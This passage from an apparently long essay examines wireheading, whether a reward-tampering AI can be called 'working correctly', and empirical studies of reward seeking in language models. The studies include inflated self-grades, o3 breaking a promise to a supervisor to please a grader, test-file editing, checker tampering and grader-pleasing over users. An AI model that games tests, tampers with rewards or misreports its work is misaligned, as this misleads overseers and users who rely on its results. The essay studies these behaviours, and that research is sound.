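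Even if the rule is perfect and nobody touches the counter, training may produce a robot that doesn't pursue reward. Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argues that many people wrongly assume a system trained with reward will come to pursue it. In his view, reward strengthens whatever computations led to it. If a person presses a reward button each time a robot puts rubbish in a bin, training strengthens the computations the robot used to recognise the rubbish, pick it up and carry it to the bin, even if the robot has never represented the button.

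The mathematics of a basic training method, known as policy gradient, makes this easier to see. Suppose a robot has a single adjustable setting θ, and that on any morning it cleans with probability

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−θ))

and idles otherwise. After it cleans, the training program changes the setting by

α × r × (1 − p),

where r is the reward and α controls the size of each step. If θ starts at 0, the robot cleans half the time. With α = 0.05 and a reward of 8, one morning's cleaning raises θ by 0.2 and the chance of cleaning to 55%. The reward determines how far the setting moves, but the robot doesn't need to know what the reward was, or that there was one.

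Turner adds that a capable robot with a settled interest in putting rubbish in bins would have a reason not to press the button. Like the realistic agent that protects its utility function, the robot could predict that pressing the button would make it more likely to press it again, until it stopped putting rubbish in bins. He thinks this is also why most people don't wirehead.

Turner argues that training can select for high reward without producing systems that aim at high reward. Evolution selected for genetic fitness, but people don't generally aim at it. Training also selects for everything that goes along with reward. If the only way to earn reward is to reach a goal that happens to be the only red object around, training selects just as strongly for reaching red objects.

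Turner's account allows that an AI could learn to tamper by accident. Suppose the office robot's single setting instead governs whether it tampers or cleans, and that it tampers only 1% of the time. If it tampers once and receives a reward of 100, the same formula raises the chance of tampering to 59% in one step. Turner advises keeping the button out of an AI's reach until the AI can predict what pressing it would do.

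Turner defines a "reward optimizer" as an agent that gets a lot of reward and reliably chooses reward without the task over the task without reward. For a person, this might mean taking the reward of eating pizza without the pizza. The definition doesn't require the agent to represent reward explicitly, so it is close to a definition by revealed preference.

The office robot's ordinary menu can't show whether it meets this definition, because cleaning also brings a reading of 8. The menu that offers cleanliness and the reading separately is a better test. To meet the definition, the robot would have to choose the reading reliably across many such menus. People might not do well on an equivalent test. Turner suspects that most would choose the pleasure of pizza without the pizza over pizza without the pleasure, unless they were really hungry, though he doesn't claim that pleasure and reward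 are the same thing.

Cohen has replied that some tasks can't be done well without aiming at reward. One example is an agent that plays a series of unfamiliar video games, with fifty attempts at each. To do well, it must find out what produces reward in each new game and then pursue it. Defenders of Turner's position answered that people do this too, without valuing reward for its own sake, because they like games or enjoy competing. Cohen considers the motive irrelevant because an agent that deliberately maximises reward will behave as his argument predicts, whatever its reason for doing so.

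The motive matters once the agent can edit the score. A player who wants the score itself will type in a winning one, but a player who enjoys winning may have no interest in doing that, even though both would have behaved the same way until then. Cohen's argument works for agents that would treat the edit as a success, and we can't tell from the games alone which agents those are.

Other critics dispute the scope of Turner's claim. In 2023 he added a note limiting the essay to methods, such as policy gradient, that adjust behaviour directly without building a model of the world. One critic objected that the limit doesn't help, because these methods can produce a network that learns to plan, and it may plan to get reward. Conversely, a method that uses a model of the world may produce a system that pursues something other than reward. The training method is therefore inconclusive evidence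 about a system's learned goal.

In late 2025 Turner withdrew part of his case. He had assumed that a system would acquire other goals before it could think about reward, as children come to care about their friends long before they learn about the brain. But language models are trained on text about reward, and about AIs that seek it, before any reinforcement learning begins. Reinforcement learning could therefore strengthen thoughts about reward from the outset, and he now considers reward optimizers more likely than he did in 2022.

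He still predicts that ordinary training will not produce one spontaneously. He says a system would prove him wrong if, more than 70% of the time and across varied tasks, it chose a higher reward signal over completing the task, without anyone having instructed or trained it specifically to maximise reward. It would also have to interfere with the signal itself. Finding an unintended way to pass a test is gaming and wouldn't count.

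### What the designers' choices reveal

An observer can also try to infer designers' preferences from their choices. Suppose the firm knows that its robot tampers one morning in ten and keeps using it. Does this reveal that the firm doesn't mind the tampering, or even that tampering is part of what it wants?

Suppose that a clean morning is worth £30 to the firm and a dirty one costs it £40 in complaints. Ten mornings with the robot are then worth

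9 × £30 − £40 = £230.

A human cleaner who never missed a morning would produce £300 of benefit but cost £100 more than the robot, leaving £200. The firm keeps the robot, which shows that it prefers nine clean mornings out of ten at the lower price to ten out of ten at the higher price. This doesn't show that the firm likes the tampering, any more than buying a cheap early flight shows that the passenger likes waking at four.

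To find out, someone could offer the firm a free repair that stopped the tampering and changed nothing else. If the firm accepted, it had only been tolerating the tampering. If it believed the offer and still refused, the tampering might be serving some purpose, as it does for the company that wants to get rid of its inspector. A refusal to pay £100 for the repair would be much weaker evidence, since the firm values ten clean mornings at only £70 more than nine clean ones and a dirty one.

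Programming assistants sometimes cut corners by writing code that contains the expected answers to a test instead of solving the problem. Writing such code is gaming rather than tampering. Turner has described Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a language model released in 2025, as cutting corners more than any other model he had used. A programmer who keeps using such a model hasn't shown that she wants fake solutions, because it may save her time even after she checks its work.

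The term "the firm" may also hide a disagreement among the people in it. The manager who renews the robot's contract sees the invoice, while the staff see the floor. If the manager doesn't know about the tampering, the renewal isn't evidence that he accepts it. The firm's purpose can also change. If it starts lending the robot to a college that teaches students how machines tamper with their rewards, then writing 100 into the counter becomes the robot's job. The agreement with the college and the staff's instructions to the robot's engineers would be better evidence of such a change than the fact that the firm kept the robot.

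Anyone who infers a ranking from the robot's choices can infer one from the firm's by the same method. The robot ranks tampering above cleaning, and the firm has the opposite ranking if it would accept the free repair. Both inferences can be sound, but the method doesn't determine which ranking is the standard for judging the robot.

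## Whether the criterion can tell a working AI from a faulty one

The robot's choices reveal one ranking and the firm's choices reveal the opposite one, so the choice-based verdict needs a further premise to make the robot's ranking the standard. The full argument is:

1. An agent's preferences are what its choices reveal.
2. An agent works correctly when it brings about what it prefers.
3. The office robot chose to tamper, and its counter now reads 100, as it predicted.
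4. Therefore, the office robot is working correctly.

The conclusion follows from the premises, and nobody disputes what the robot did, so a critic has to reject either the claim about preferences or the claim about working correctly.

Concluding that an AI is working correctly just because it chose to wirehead requires the strong claim that preferences are nothing more than patterns in choice. That claim is hard to maintain when an observer can't infer a preference ranking from choices without making assumptions about the agent's beliefs and planning.

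Even if a wireheading AI's behavior reveals that it prefers wireheading, revealed preference theory doesn't show that the AI is working correctly. Economists infer a shopper's preferences to explain or predict what she buys, and they don't conclude from them that she is working correctly. A cashier who steals from the till may bring about exactly what he prefers, but he isn't doing his job correctly.

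### The best case for the argument

The argument's strongest support is Yudkowsky's 2012 comment that a wireheading AI performs exactly as its programmers defined it. If a robot ranks options only by the reading on its counter, it has no wish for a clean floor to neglect. Another commenter made a similar point about an agent whose goal is a certain sensory input. If the agent produces that input, it is optimising its goal, and calling this cheating wrongly assumes that it had a goal in the outside world.

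The standard description of reinforcement learning seems to support this. Roff (2020), in *Expected Utilitarianism*, quotes a textbook by Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto in which the agent's "sole objective" is to maximise its total reward in the long run. She compares such an agent to a hedonistic utilitarian, who judges each act by the pleasure it produces. A robot with that objective does better by collecting a reward of 100 than a reward of 8.

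However, Roff also points out that this description treats the agent and its environment as separate and places the reward outside the agent's control. A chess player can move the pieces, but she can't change the size of the board. A robot that writes its own reward violates this assumption, so we can't use the textbook's description of the ordinary case to decide whether the robot is working correctly.

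Yudkowsky's comment doesn't settle the question either. In *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*, the AI researcher Richard Loosemore quotes a 2008 passage where Yudkowsky describes a kind of technical failure in which an AI's code doesn't do what its programmer thinks it does, "though it faithfully executes as you programmed it". So Yudkowsky accepts that an AI can execute its program perfectly and still fail. His comment is most useful as advice about repairs, because engineers who accept it will examine the robot's objective instead of looking for a broken part.

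### A test that nothing fails

Suppose the firm returns the robot under warranty because it tampers. The manufacturer replies that the robot chose to tamper, so it prefers tampering and is working correctly. The same argument would have excused a week of idling. The manufacturer infers the robot's preference from its choice, then judges the choice by that preference, so no choice can count as a malfunction and the warranty covers nothing the robot chooses to do. In effect, the manufacturer is using the utility function that assigns 1 to whatever an agent did.

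A defender could reply that the robot might still fail to bring about what it chose, for example by trying to write 100 into a worn counter that stores only 10. This would be a failure by the robot's own ranking, but it happens after the choice. To recognise it, the observer needs evidence of what the robot was trying to do, because someone who saw only the result could say that the robot preferred a reading of 10.

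Philosophers of technology have faced the same difficulty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Philosophy of Computer Science* describes theories in which an artefact's function depends only on its actual physical capacities. Critics object that these theories leave no independent measure of correctness. Under such a theory, a kettle with a broken heating element would no longer have the function of boiling water, so its inability to boil water wouldn't be a fault.

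The entry also quotes the philosopher Saul Kripke, who wrote in 1982 that machines can give wrong answers because wires melt and gears slip. But whether this counts as a malfunction depends on the program its designer intended. Another designer might want to use melting wires, in which case "a machine that is malfunctioning for me is behaving perfectly for him."

Kripke's book includes an invented operation called quus, which makes the point easier to see:

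x quus y = x + y if x and y are both less than 57, and 5 otherwise.

An adding machine whose gears slip on large numbers might give 5 as the answer to 68 + 57. If its function is whatever it does, it may be a perfect quus machine. To say it has made a mistake, we have to appeal to something else, such as the fact that its designer wanted it to add.

Quus is also a problem for the purpose-based verdict. Kripke used it in a sceptical argument that nothing in a person's past determines whether she meant plus or quus. He presented this as Wittgenstein's argument "as it struck Kripke", according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke’s Wittgenstein*. The firm never considered every situation its robot might face, so its purpose may be indefinite in unusual cases, such as whether to mop around a sleeping dog. But its purpose is definite enough to cover a dirty floor and a false reading.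 Someone who accepted Kripke's doubt completely couldn't say what the robot preferred either, so the doubt doesn't favour the choice-based verdict.

A ranking inferred from choices is also used differently from a standard. In *Computational Intention*, the computer scientist Raymond Turner (2020) illustrates the difference with a program that finds the greatest common divisor of two numbers. If engineers have adopted the definition of a greatest common divisor as their specification, and the program returns 6 for 24 and 36 instead of 12, they correct the program. But someone who found the program on a scrap of paper might run it a few times and guess that it computes greatest common divisors. If it then returned 6 for 24 and 36, she would give up her guess rather than correct the program.

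An observer who infers a robot's preferences is guessing at them. If the observer ranks tampering as the robot's first preference and the robot then chooses cleaning from the same options, the observer revises the ranking, and nobody sends the robot for repair. The guess becomes a specification only if someone adopts it as one. Raymond Turner describes how software developers study what their clients need, revise their account until it is stable, and then hold the software to it. The firm could similarly record how the robot behaved in March and require it to keep behaving that way. A departure would then be a malfunction, but only because the firm had made the record a standard.

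### Judging a choice by a stable pattern

A defender of the argument can drop the idea that a single choice defines a preference. Then an agent prefers an option if it chooses that option consistently across different sets of alternatives and when it has correct information. The agent malfunctions when its choices depart from that pattern.

A hypothetical robot has the utility function a × cleanliness + b × counter reading, and its engineers have set a to 1 and b to 0. On 199 mornings out of 200, cleaning is worth 8 to the robot and tampering is worth nothing, so it cleans. On the other morning, a random memory fault changes b to 1. Cleaning is then worth 16 and tampering 100, so the robot tampers. The fault disappears overnight, and the robot cleans again the next day.

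The original argument implies that the robot preferred tampering that morning and was working correctly, while the repaired version implies that it prefers cleaning and that the tampering was a malfunction. The repaired version is right, and the observer reached its conclusion without asking the firm what the robot is for.

The observer needs more than a count of mornings to tell why the robot tampered. Under the formula for agents that err more often between close options, a record of 199 mornings of cleaning and one of tampering implies that β times the difference in utility is ln 199, or about 5.3. But the formula doesn't describe a random memory fault, which has nothing to do with how close the options are. The robot might also have tampered because that was the only day someone left the access panel open. Engineers could test this by restoring a saved copy of the robot from that morning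 and running it fifty times with the panel open. If it cleaned every time, the tampering was probably a random fault. If it tampered every time, the open panel would explain it.

The repaired criterion can detect a brief fault but not a permanent one. If b is stuck at 1 from the day the robot leaves the factory, the robot will tamper on every menu that allows it, even with correct information. Under the repaired criterion, this tampering is a preference and not a malfunction. If the fault cleared for one morning and the robot cleaned, the criterion would classify the cleaning as the malfunction.

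*On malfunctioning software* (Floridi, Fresco and Primiero, 2014) describes a starter motor with a few missing teeth, which usually starts the car but fails when the gap lines up with the flywheel. Floridi and colleagues count it as faulty because it is less reliable than people can justifiably expect of that type of motor. The revealed-preference criterion lacks such a standard. The motor's own record wouldn't reveal the fault if the teeth had always been missing. A defender of the criterion could compare the office robot with others of the same model, but that wouldn't reveal a mistake that the firm had built into all of them. Floridi and colleagues similarly warn against judging a broken dart gun by comparing it only with other broken ones.

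The defender must also decide which conditions are normal. Suppose a robot's processor makes errors above 35°C, so that it cleans on cool mornings and tampers on hot ones. Its choices are consistent once the observer takes temperature into account. An engineer would call the hot mornings abnormal if the firm had designed the processor for lower temperatures, but that again relies on the designers' purpose. The defender might instead look at the robot's own precautions. If it turned on the air conditioning on cool mornings to avoid tampering later, that would be evidence that the tampering was an error by its own standard. But a robot with b stuck at 1 would have no reason to take such precautions.

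### Whether software can malfunction

An argument by Floridi and colleagues also seems to support the choice-based side. They claim that copies of a piece of software can neither dysfunction nor misfunction. An artefact dysfunctions when it does its job less reliably or effectively than people can justifiably expect of its type, and misfunctions when it does its job but has some harmful and avoidable side effect.

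Suppose a programmer means to write a program that multiplies two numbers, but types a plus sign instead. Given 3 and 4, the program returns 7 instead of 12. Every copy does the same, so no copy is less reliable than the others. Floridi and colleagues conclude that each copy correctly does what its code defines, and that the mistake belongs to the designer. They apply the same reasoning to a 2008 update for the video game *EVE Online*. The update included a file with the same name as one the operating system needed to start, and it stopped several thousand computers from starting. They conclude that no copy of the update malfunctioned, because every copy had the same defect.

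If the office robot's software selects the option with the highest reading, every copy will choose to tamper when it can. By the same reasoning, no copy malfunctions. But something may still have gone wrong, because Floridi and colleagues hold that a design can fail to meet its specification. They also allow that a type of software can misfunction in a limited sense, if a comparable program could do the same job without the harmful side effect.

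Other philosophers classify these errors differently. Dewhurst (2020), in *There Is No Such Thing As Miscomputation*, argues that there are hardware problems and programming errors but no distinct kind of computational malfunction. Fresco and Primiero (2013), in *Miscomputation*, treat malfunction as only one type of computational error. Neither view gives a reason to think that a program that adds when it should multiply is free of mistakes.

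De Haas and Houkes (2025), in *Can't Software Malfunction?*, reject the claim that every failure comes from either the hardware or the design. They say it assumes that software is a self-contained unit that gives engineers complete control of a machine. Software is too complex for any technique to find every fault reliably, and many people and processes create and run it. Its performance can vary in undesirable ways even if the hardware works and nobody has made a design error. They say there is generally no single clear answer to what failed and why. Such an answer seems especially unlikely for a robot that learned during training to tamper, since no engineer wrote an instruction to do so.

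### Four standards for the same robot

People who disagree about whether the robot is working correctly are often applying different standards. The updated Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry separates two of them. A machine malfunctions if it doesn't behave as its program requires, while a program is flawed if it doesn't meet its specification. Raymond Turner's *Varieties of Correctness* (2018) cites the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, as a fatal example of flawed software. The designers' purpose may also differ from the specification they wrote, and the robot's preference may differ from all of these.

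Suppose the firm's specification requires at least 8 units of cleanliness each morning, and its purpose is an office where the staff can work. Most of the robots in the table run a program that picks the option with the highest predicted counter reading, but the robot with the memory fault runs one that picks the option with the most predicted cleanliness. The table treats the agent's own preference as the ranking it would consistently follow if it had correct information.

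| Case | Program as written | Specification | Designers' purpose | Agent's own preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The robot knowingly tampers | Met | Failed | Failed | Met |
| With its panel locked, it clears the desks | Met | Met | Failed | Met |
| A random memory fault makes it tamper once | Failed | Failed | Failed | Failed |
| It wrongly believes the panel is locked, so it cleans | Met | Met | Met | Failed |
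| A laboratory wants a high reading, and it tampers | Met | Met | Met | Met |

The first three cases need different repairs. Engineers would need to change the program of the robot that knowingly tampers, or protect its counter. They would need to rewrite the desk-clearing robot's specification to protect documents, and then change its program to match. The robot with the memory fault needs new memory.

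The agent's preference would be an odd standard for repairs, as the robot that wrongly believes its panel is locked shows. The floor is clean and the staff can work, but the robot has missed a reading of 100 that it would have preferred. If a technician corrected its belief, the robot could tamper the next morning. No firm would pay for that repair, even though it would be successful by the robot's own preference.

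In the laboratory, engineers are testing whether their counters resist tampering, and they have specified that the robot should produce a reading of 100 by any available means. This robot makes the same movements as the office robot that knowingly tampers, but it meets every standard. Kripke's designer who wants the wires to melt is in a similar position to the engineers. Like the AI that tricked the unwelcome inspector, the laboratory robot isn't strictly wireheading, so it can't help show that a wireheading AI is working correctly.

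A standard based on purpose also depends on whose purpose we choose. If a thief reprogrammed the office robot to unlock the doors at night, it would be working correctly for the thief but not for the firm. The standard can still identify faults once we choose a purpose, because the robot would fail even the thief if it unlocked the wrong door.

Designers could adopt the agent's preference as their standard for whether it works correctly. The makers of a video game, for example, might want a character to pursue whatever it comes to prefer, even if that means tampering with its own score. The second premise would then be true of that character, but only because its makers chose that standard. They would still need a way to identify the character's preferences that allows for some of its choices being mistakes.

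### An AI that knows what its designers meant

Loosemore denies that a highly intelligent AI would carry on with something its designers plainly didn't mean. His main example is an AI programmed to maximise human happiness that decides to put everyone on a permanent dopamine drip. He argues that such an AI would know its concepts were imprecise, its knowledge open to revision and its reasoning liable to error, so it would have reason to suspect a mistake when its designers protested. Yet people who describe these scenarios assume that the AI will treat its conclusions as beyond question, which Loosemore calls the "Doctrine of Logical Infallibility". He considers such an AI incoherent, and expects that it would notice the problem and modify itself, probably becoming safer.

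Rob Bensinger, who writes about AI risk, replied that an AI can understand exactly what its programmers meant without having the goal of doing what they meant. In the same way, a chess player knows that her opponent wants to win, but this gives her no reason to help him.

Bensinger's reply works for the office robot. The robot cares only about its counter, and 100 is still a higher reading than 8 when the manager protests. The protest matters to the robot only if the manager might change the reading. The robot can know that its predictions are fallible and check them carefully, but checking them won't make it care about the floor.

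Loosemore's argument is stronger for an AI whose goal is to do what its designers mean. If it misinterprets them, it makes an error by its own standard, and their protest is evidence of that error. The robot that uses its reward rule as evidence of its designers' intent has this goal. But designers have to give an AI this goal, and Loosemore doesn't show that an AI would adopt it just by being intelligent.

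Loosemore also discusses an earlier exchange between Yudkowsky and Hibbard about an AI trained to recognise smiling human faces. Yudkowsky warned that it might fill the galaxy with tiny molecular smiley faces, because its training had not taught it to exclude them. Hibbard objected that an AI able to control a galaxy could surely tell a tiny smiley face from a human one. It probably could, but that won't stop it from making the tiny faces if the code that sets its goal counts both kinds as smiles.

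Loosemore proposes that designers add code to make the AI check with them whenever its plan might conflict with their intentions. Yudkowsky had called such a check an extremely good idea, but warned that an AI trying to maximise its programmers' satisfaction might rewire their brains so that they approved. Loosemore asks why the AI would do this without first asking whether it was allowed to.

I think the answer depends on how the designers write the check.

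Requiring the AI to have approval before it does anything to anyone rules out rewiring the programmers, whereas an AI that only aims to get approval could get it by rewiring them. Like the prior-approval requirement, Everitt and Hutter's rule works by removing tampering from the agent's permitted actions. Designers who require prior approval would still have to define what counts as a free decision, since an AI can also influence people by choosing what to tell them.

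### Correct, safe and good

An AI that works correctly can still be dangerous. Floridi and colleagues describe a camera that takes good pictures but overheats and may burn the photographer. They call this a misfunction because other cameras take pictures without overheating. They don't call a petrol car's pollution a misfunction, because burning petrol inevitably pollutes, so the car harms people while working correctly. They expect that people might start to regard pollution as a misfunction if clean cars became widely available at a similar cost.

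An office robot might clean the floor and then write 100 into its counter. It would have done its main job, but the false reading could mislead the firm about when the robot needed servicing. Under Floridi and colleagues' definition, this would be a misfunction of the design, because a comparable robot could clean without falsifying its reading.

A faulty machine can also be safe. A cleaning robot that won't start is useless but unlikely to hurt anyone. One that tampers with its counter and then sits idle also fails its purpose but does little harm. If it started blocking anyone who tried to reset the counter, it would become dangerous, even though it might still be following its program and getting what it preferred.

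A machine can also work correctly while doing something bad. A firm under investigation might buy a robot to shred evidence, specify the task accurately and get a robot that prefers shredding to anything else. If the robot shredded every page, it would meet all four standards in the table by destroying evidence.

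## Choice tests on language models

Language models are much easier to test than rats or shoppers because researchers can give them thousands of choices in an afternoon, then retrain them and repeat the test. But few of these tests offer a choice between reward and the model's task. One of the few experiments designed to study wireheading let models set their own reward.

In *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (November 2025), David Africa and Hans Ting trained two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, on three tasks: classifying film reviews as positive or negative, doing single-digit arithmetic, and summarising news articles in one sentence. Each training run lasted 500 rounds under one of three conditions.

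| Condition | Does the model grade its own answer? | What sets the reward |
|---|---|---|
| Control | No | An external score |
| Honest | Yes | An external score |
| Selfgrade | Yes | The model's own grade |

A perfect self-grade always earned a reward of 1. Llama's summaries scored about 0.20 in the Control condition, so Llama could gain about 0.80 a round by giving them a perfect grade.

In the Selfgrade condition, Llama's reward for summaries rose to about 0.95 while its true score sank to about 0.05. Africa and Ting measured grade inflation, the average grade minus the average true score, at about 0.92 for summaries and 0.20 for film reviews. In the Honest condition, where inflating a grade earned nothing, inflation on summaries was still about 0.55. The link to reward therefore accounts for roughly 0.37 of the 0.92, and the rest looks like ordinary overconfidence. On the other two tasks,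 where right answers are clearer, the Honest models showed almost no inflation or graded themselves too harshly.

These grades show a trained habit but don't establish a preference for reward. Africa and Ting used a policy-gradient method, which doesn't require the model to represent the reward. The models also didn't have to give up the task to get the reward, because they gave the answer and the grade as separate outputs. Mistral, for example, got 75% of its arithmetic right and still inflated its grades. Llama's summaries may have deteriorated simply because nothing in the Selfgrade condition rewarded good ones.

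Researchers could distinguish habit from preference by convincing a trained Selfgrade model that only low grades would now earn reward. A model that preferred reward would start giving itself low grades, while one with only a habit would keep giving itself full marks. Africa and Ting didn't run this test, and they caution that larger models might resist inflating their grades or inflate them more subtly.

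### Fitting a ranking to a model's answers

A preference should also show up across many different choices, and several groups have checked whether language models' choices fit any ranking at all. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, gave 23 models pairs drawn from 500 short descriptions of the world, such as one in which the model receives a pet parrot and one in which AIs gain the right to own property. The model had to reply with A or B. The researchers repeated the questions with the options in both orders, then fitted a utility to each outcome that varies randomly around an average μ with variance σ². The chance that a model picks x over y is then

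P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)),

where Φ converts the result into a probability using the normal curve. If the averages differ by 1 and each variance is 0.5, the model picks x about 84% of the time.

The fit improved as models got larger. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples were circular, compared with the 25% expected from coin tosses, where two of the eight possible sets of answers are circular. The fitted utilities also had some power to predict answers to the open questions Mazeika and colleagues asked, such as which painting to save from a fire. The largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time.

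Larger models also valued some states for what they would probably lead to. This pattern disappeared when the researchers made the links between states unrealistic, which suggests the models were treating those states as means. Larger models were also less inclined to accept futures in which their own strong preferences had been reversed. This resembles the behavior of the realistic agent that protects its utility function, though Mazeika and colleagues say it doesn't show that today's models actively resist such changes.

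A consistent ranking can have anything at the top, and this one didn't include the reward signal. The choices also had no consequences, because the model wouldn't receive what it chose. Mazeika and colleagues therefore describe their main method as stated preference, meaning that they asked the models what they preferred.

### Wording, order and consequences

A model's answers can depend on details that should not matter. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) reports that the cultural preferences models expressed shifted greatly when researchers reversed an answer scale or changed the reply format. Asking each question in both orders only partly solves this problem. A model that always picked the first option would then choose each outcome half the time, and a fitted utility function would make it look indifferent among all the outcomes, however bad some of them were.

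*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026), however, proposes that circular answers are a sign of several orderings in the same model rather than noise. Suppose a model answers by one of three rankings, each a third of the time: A, B, C; or B, C, A; or C, A, B. It will then choose A over B, B over C, and C over A, each two times in three. The totals are circular even though every answer came from a consistent ranking. If this is what happens, there may be no single answer to what the model prefers.

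Other studies compare what models say in general with what they choose in a particular case. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) calls the general answers stated preferences and the particular ones revealed preferences. For example, researchers might ask a model whether it is acceptable to sacrifice one life to save five, then tell it that it controls a trolley heading for five people. The size of the gap depends on which answers the researchers allow. *Mind the Gap* (2026) found that models' stated rankings are much closer to their forced choices in particular cases when the models can give neutral answers to the general questions. Letting them stay neutral in the particular cases reduces the correlation to around zero or below, because many models keep answering that it depends.

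Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, object that the trolley is hypothetical too, so choosing what to do with it reveals no more than any other answer. In their own experiments, 20 models had to perform whichever task they chose. One experiment offered a short version of a task and a version with twice as many items. Some tasks were tedious, such as alphabetising words or converting temperatures, and others were creative, such as writing metaphors or crossword clues. Among tasks with the same length of output, models usually chose the shorter version more often for tedious tasks than for creative ones, and the difference was larger in more generally capable models.

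In another experiment, the models chose which of two questions to answer, and they tended to avoid questions whose honest answer the asker wouldn't want to hear. The estimated penalty was 310 points on the Elo scale used in chess, which means that a model would pick such a question over an otherwise similar one only about 14% of the time. The models' favourites were questions that the researchers had written to elicit the sort of text models produce when left to write freely.

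This is closer to the economists' idea of a choice with something at stake, but only if the model cares which task it performs. Wang and colleagues avoid the question of whether models feel anything and define a preference as a disposition to choose. By that definition, a stable habit of picking short lists is a preference, though it may have nothing to do with whether the model would mind doing the long one.

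Six of the 20 models also had such a strong position bias that, between equally attractive questions, they would choose the one in a particular position at least 76% of the time. Excluding those six somewhat weakened the link between capability and consistent choices for questions. A similar exclusion for a separate set of occupational tasks left no clear link. Wang and colleagues prefer the unfiltered results because a circular set of choices is incoherent whatever caused it. The unfiltered results are a fair measure of coherence, but they don't help identify a model's preferences.

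Wang and colleagues' results count against the simple theory that models come to like whatever earned them reward. Developers often reward models for doing tedious work, yet the models avoided it. Wang and colleagues suggest that many of these preferences emerged without anyone training for them, although they couldn't check how the models chose before the final stages of training. Offering a model something it tends to choose may not work as an incentive. They cite a 2026 study in which Zhou and Ackerman tried to use models' preferences to improve their work and found no reliable effect.

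### Setting the grader against the developer

None of these menus includes reward. A language model in reinforcement learning usually gets its reward from a grader, an automated process that scores its output. When the grader rewards what the developers intend, a model that pursues high scores behaves just like one that pursues what the developers intend. The remedy is to offer the two separately, much as the office robot's menu separates cleanliness from the reading.

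Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separated the two by changing what models believed. The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. In one copy's documents, the grader preferred a certain style of code and users preferred the opposite. The other copy's documents reversed this. The measure is

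gap = R(grader wants f, users want the opposite) − R(grader wants the opposite, users want f),

where R is how often the model writes code with feature f. A positive gap means that the model sides with the grader. Other versions replaced the users with OpenAI's leadership or with an invented European law. The documents had to set two parties against each other because a model that learned only what the grader liked might infer that users liked it too. They also never described an AI acting on these preferences, so the models had no behaviour to copy.

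The most striking result comes from a test of honesty in which a model has to promise a supervisor that it won't use a certain editing tool, but needs the tool to finish its coding task. Højmark and colleagues tested an early and a late version of OpenAI's o3, both saved during a training run that included no safety training. The table shows how often each version broke its promise.

| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
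|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

In both columns, the documents said that OpenAI's leadership wanted the opposite of what the grader rewarded. The late version had been breaking its promise about 87% of the time before it saw any documents, so its behaviour changed because it learned that honesty would be rewarded. A similar difference appeared in a test that tempted the models to falsify a report.

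This is better evidence of a preference than the inflated grades, because a fixed habit of breaking promises would have produced similar rates in both columns. Højmark and colleagues also tested two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained on coding problems until they learned to pass by editing the test files. Although the documents did not cover editing tests, the average gap in favour of the grader on one coding style rose from 33 to 86 points in gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5. At least in gpt-oss-120b, learning one way to tamper seems to have produced a broader tendency to please the grader.

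The trend across training comes from a single run of one family of models, mostly on short programming tasks. The method also can't distinguish a model that seeks approval for its own sake from one that seeks it to avoid being retrained. Breaking the promise also completed the task, so the model had to choose between the grader and the leadership, but not between reward and the task. The test therefore doesn't show that the late version of o3 meets Turner's definition of a reward optimizer, which is a model that reliably chooses reward without completing the task over completing the task without reward.

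One of the transcripts comes closer. A user asked a late version of o3 for an odd number, but information attached to the request showed that a grader was rewarding even ones. The model tried to satisfy the grader instead of the user. Højmark and colleagues hand-picked this example, so it shows only that such a choice can happen.

Models that are simply offered this choice may also recognise the test. In one transcript, a model reasons that it should side with users because that is what graders will reward. An observer would record a preference for serving users, although the model was trying to please a grader. This is partly why Højmark and colleagues changed models' beliefs through training instead of stating the grader's wishes in the prompt. They aren't sure the method will work on models capable enough to notice the change.

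### Whether permission changes the behaviour

Telling a model that exploiting a test is fine may change more than whether the exploit counts as "hacking", a word that implies the developers don't want it. In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that models that learned to hack their rewards in training also began to misbehave in other situations. They also found that telling a model during training that hacking was acceptable, a technique called inoculation prompting, changed how far the misbehaviour spread. Højmark and colleagues suggest that the technique works by narrowing the gap between what developers say they want and what they reward.

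*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) reports a similar result from separate experiments. Models that learned to hack became more misaligned in other ways, but models whose training prompts presented hacking as aligned behaviour scored about the same as models that never learned to hack.

Permission can also affect whether the hacking persists. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) trained a small model entirely on examples of hacked coding problems. When the training prompts told the model to hack, it later hacked less and solved more problems correctly than when they didn't. Four instructions unrelated to hacking worked much worse, so adding text alone doesn't explain the effect.

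In *Countdown-Code* (2026), models could solve arithmetic puzzles honestly or tamper with the file that checked their answers. When their training prompts included a hint about this loophole, two models exploited it nearly 100% of the time. The tampering almost disappeared once the researchers removed the hint. An observer would have inferred a strong preference for tampering from the training runs alone, and the opposite from the later runs alone. The paper concludes that the behaviour depended on the prompt and that the models had not deeply internalised it.

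In these experiments, permission can therefore change the model's later behavior as well as the label, because the inoculation prompt is part of what the model learns from. When the company wanted its unwelcome inspector to press the button, its wishes changed the verdict on the AI but not the software.

A general belief that hacking is acceptable may not be enough to prevent wider misalignment, though. *Shallow Beliefs* also describes a model trained on documents saying that reward hacking is compatible with being aligned. The model came to affirm this, even in debates and under hostile questioning, and described its own hacks more favourably, but the paper concludes that the documents did not prevent the misalignment. The prompts may work partly by tying the hacking to a particular context, which would also explain why it vanished with the hint in *Countdown-Code*. If so, a similar context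 could bring it back. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) warns that common remedies can hide misalignment in this way, so a model that behaves well in ordinary tests may still misbehave when a prompt resembles its training.

### Scoring the runs that cheated

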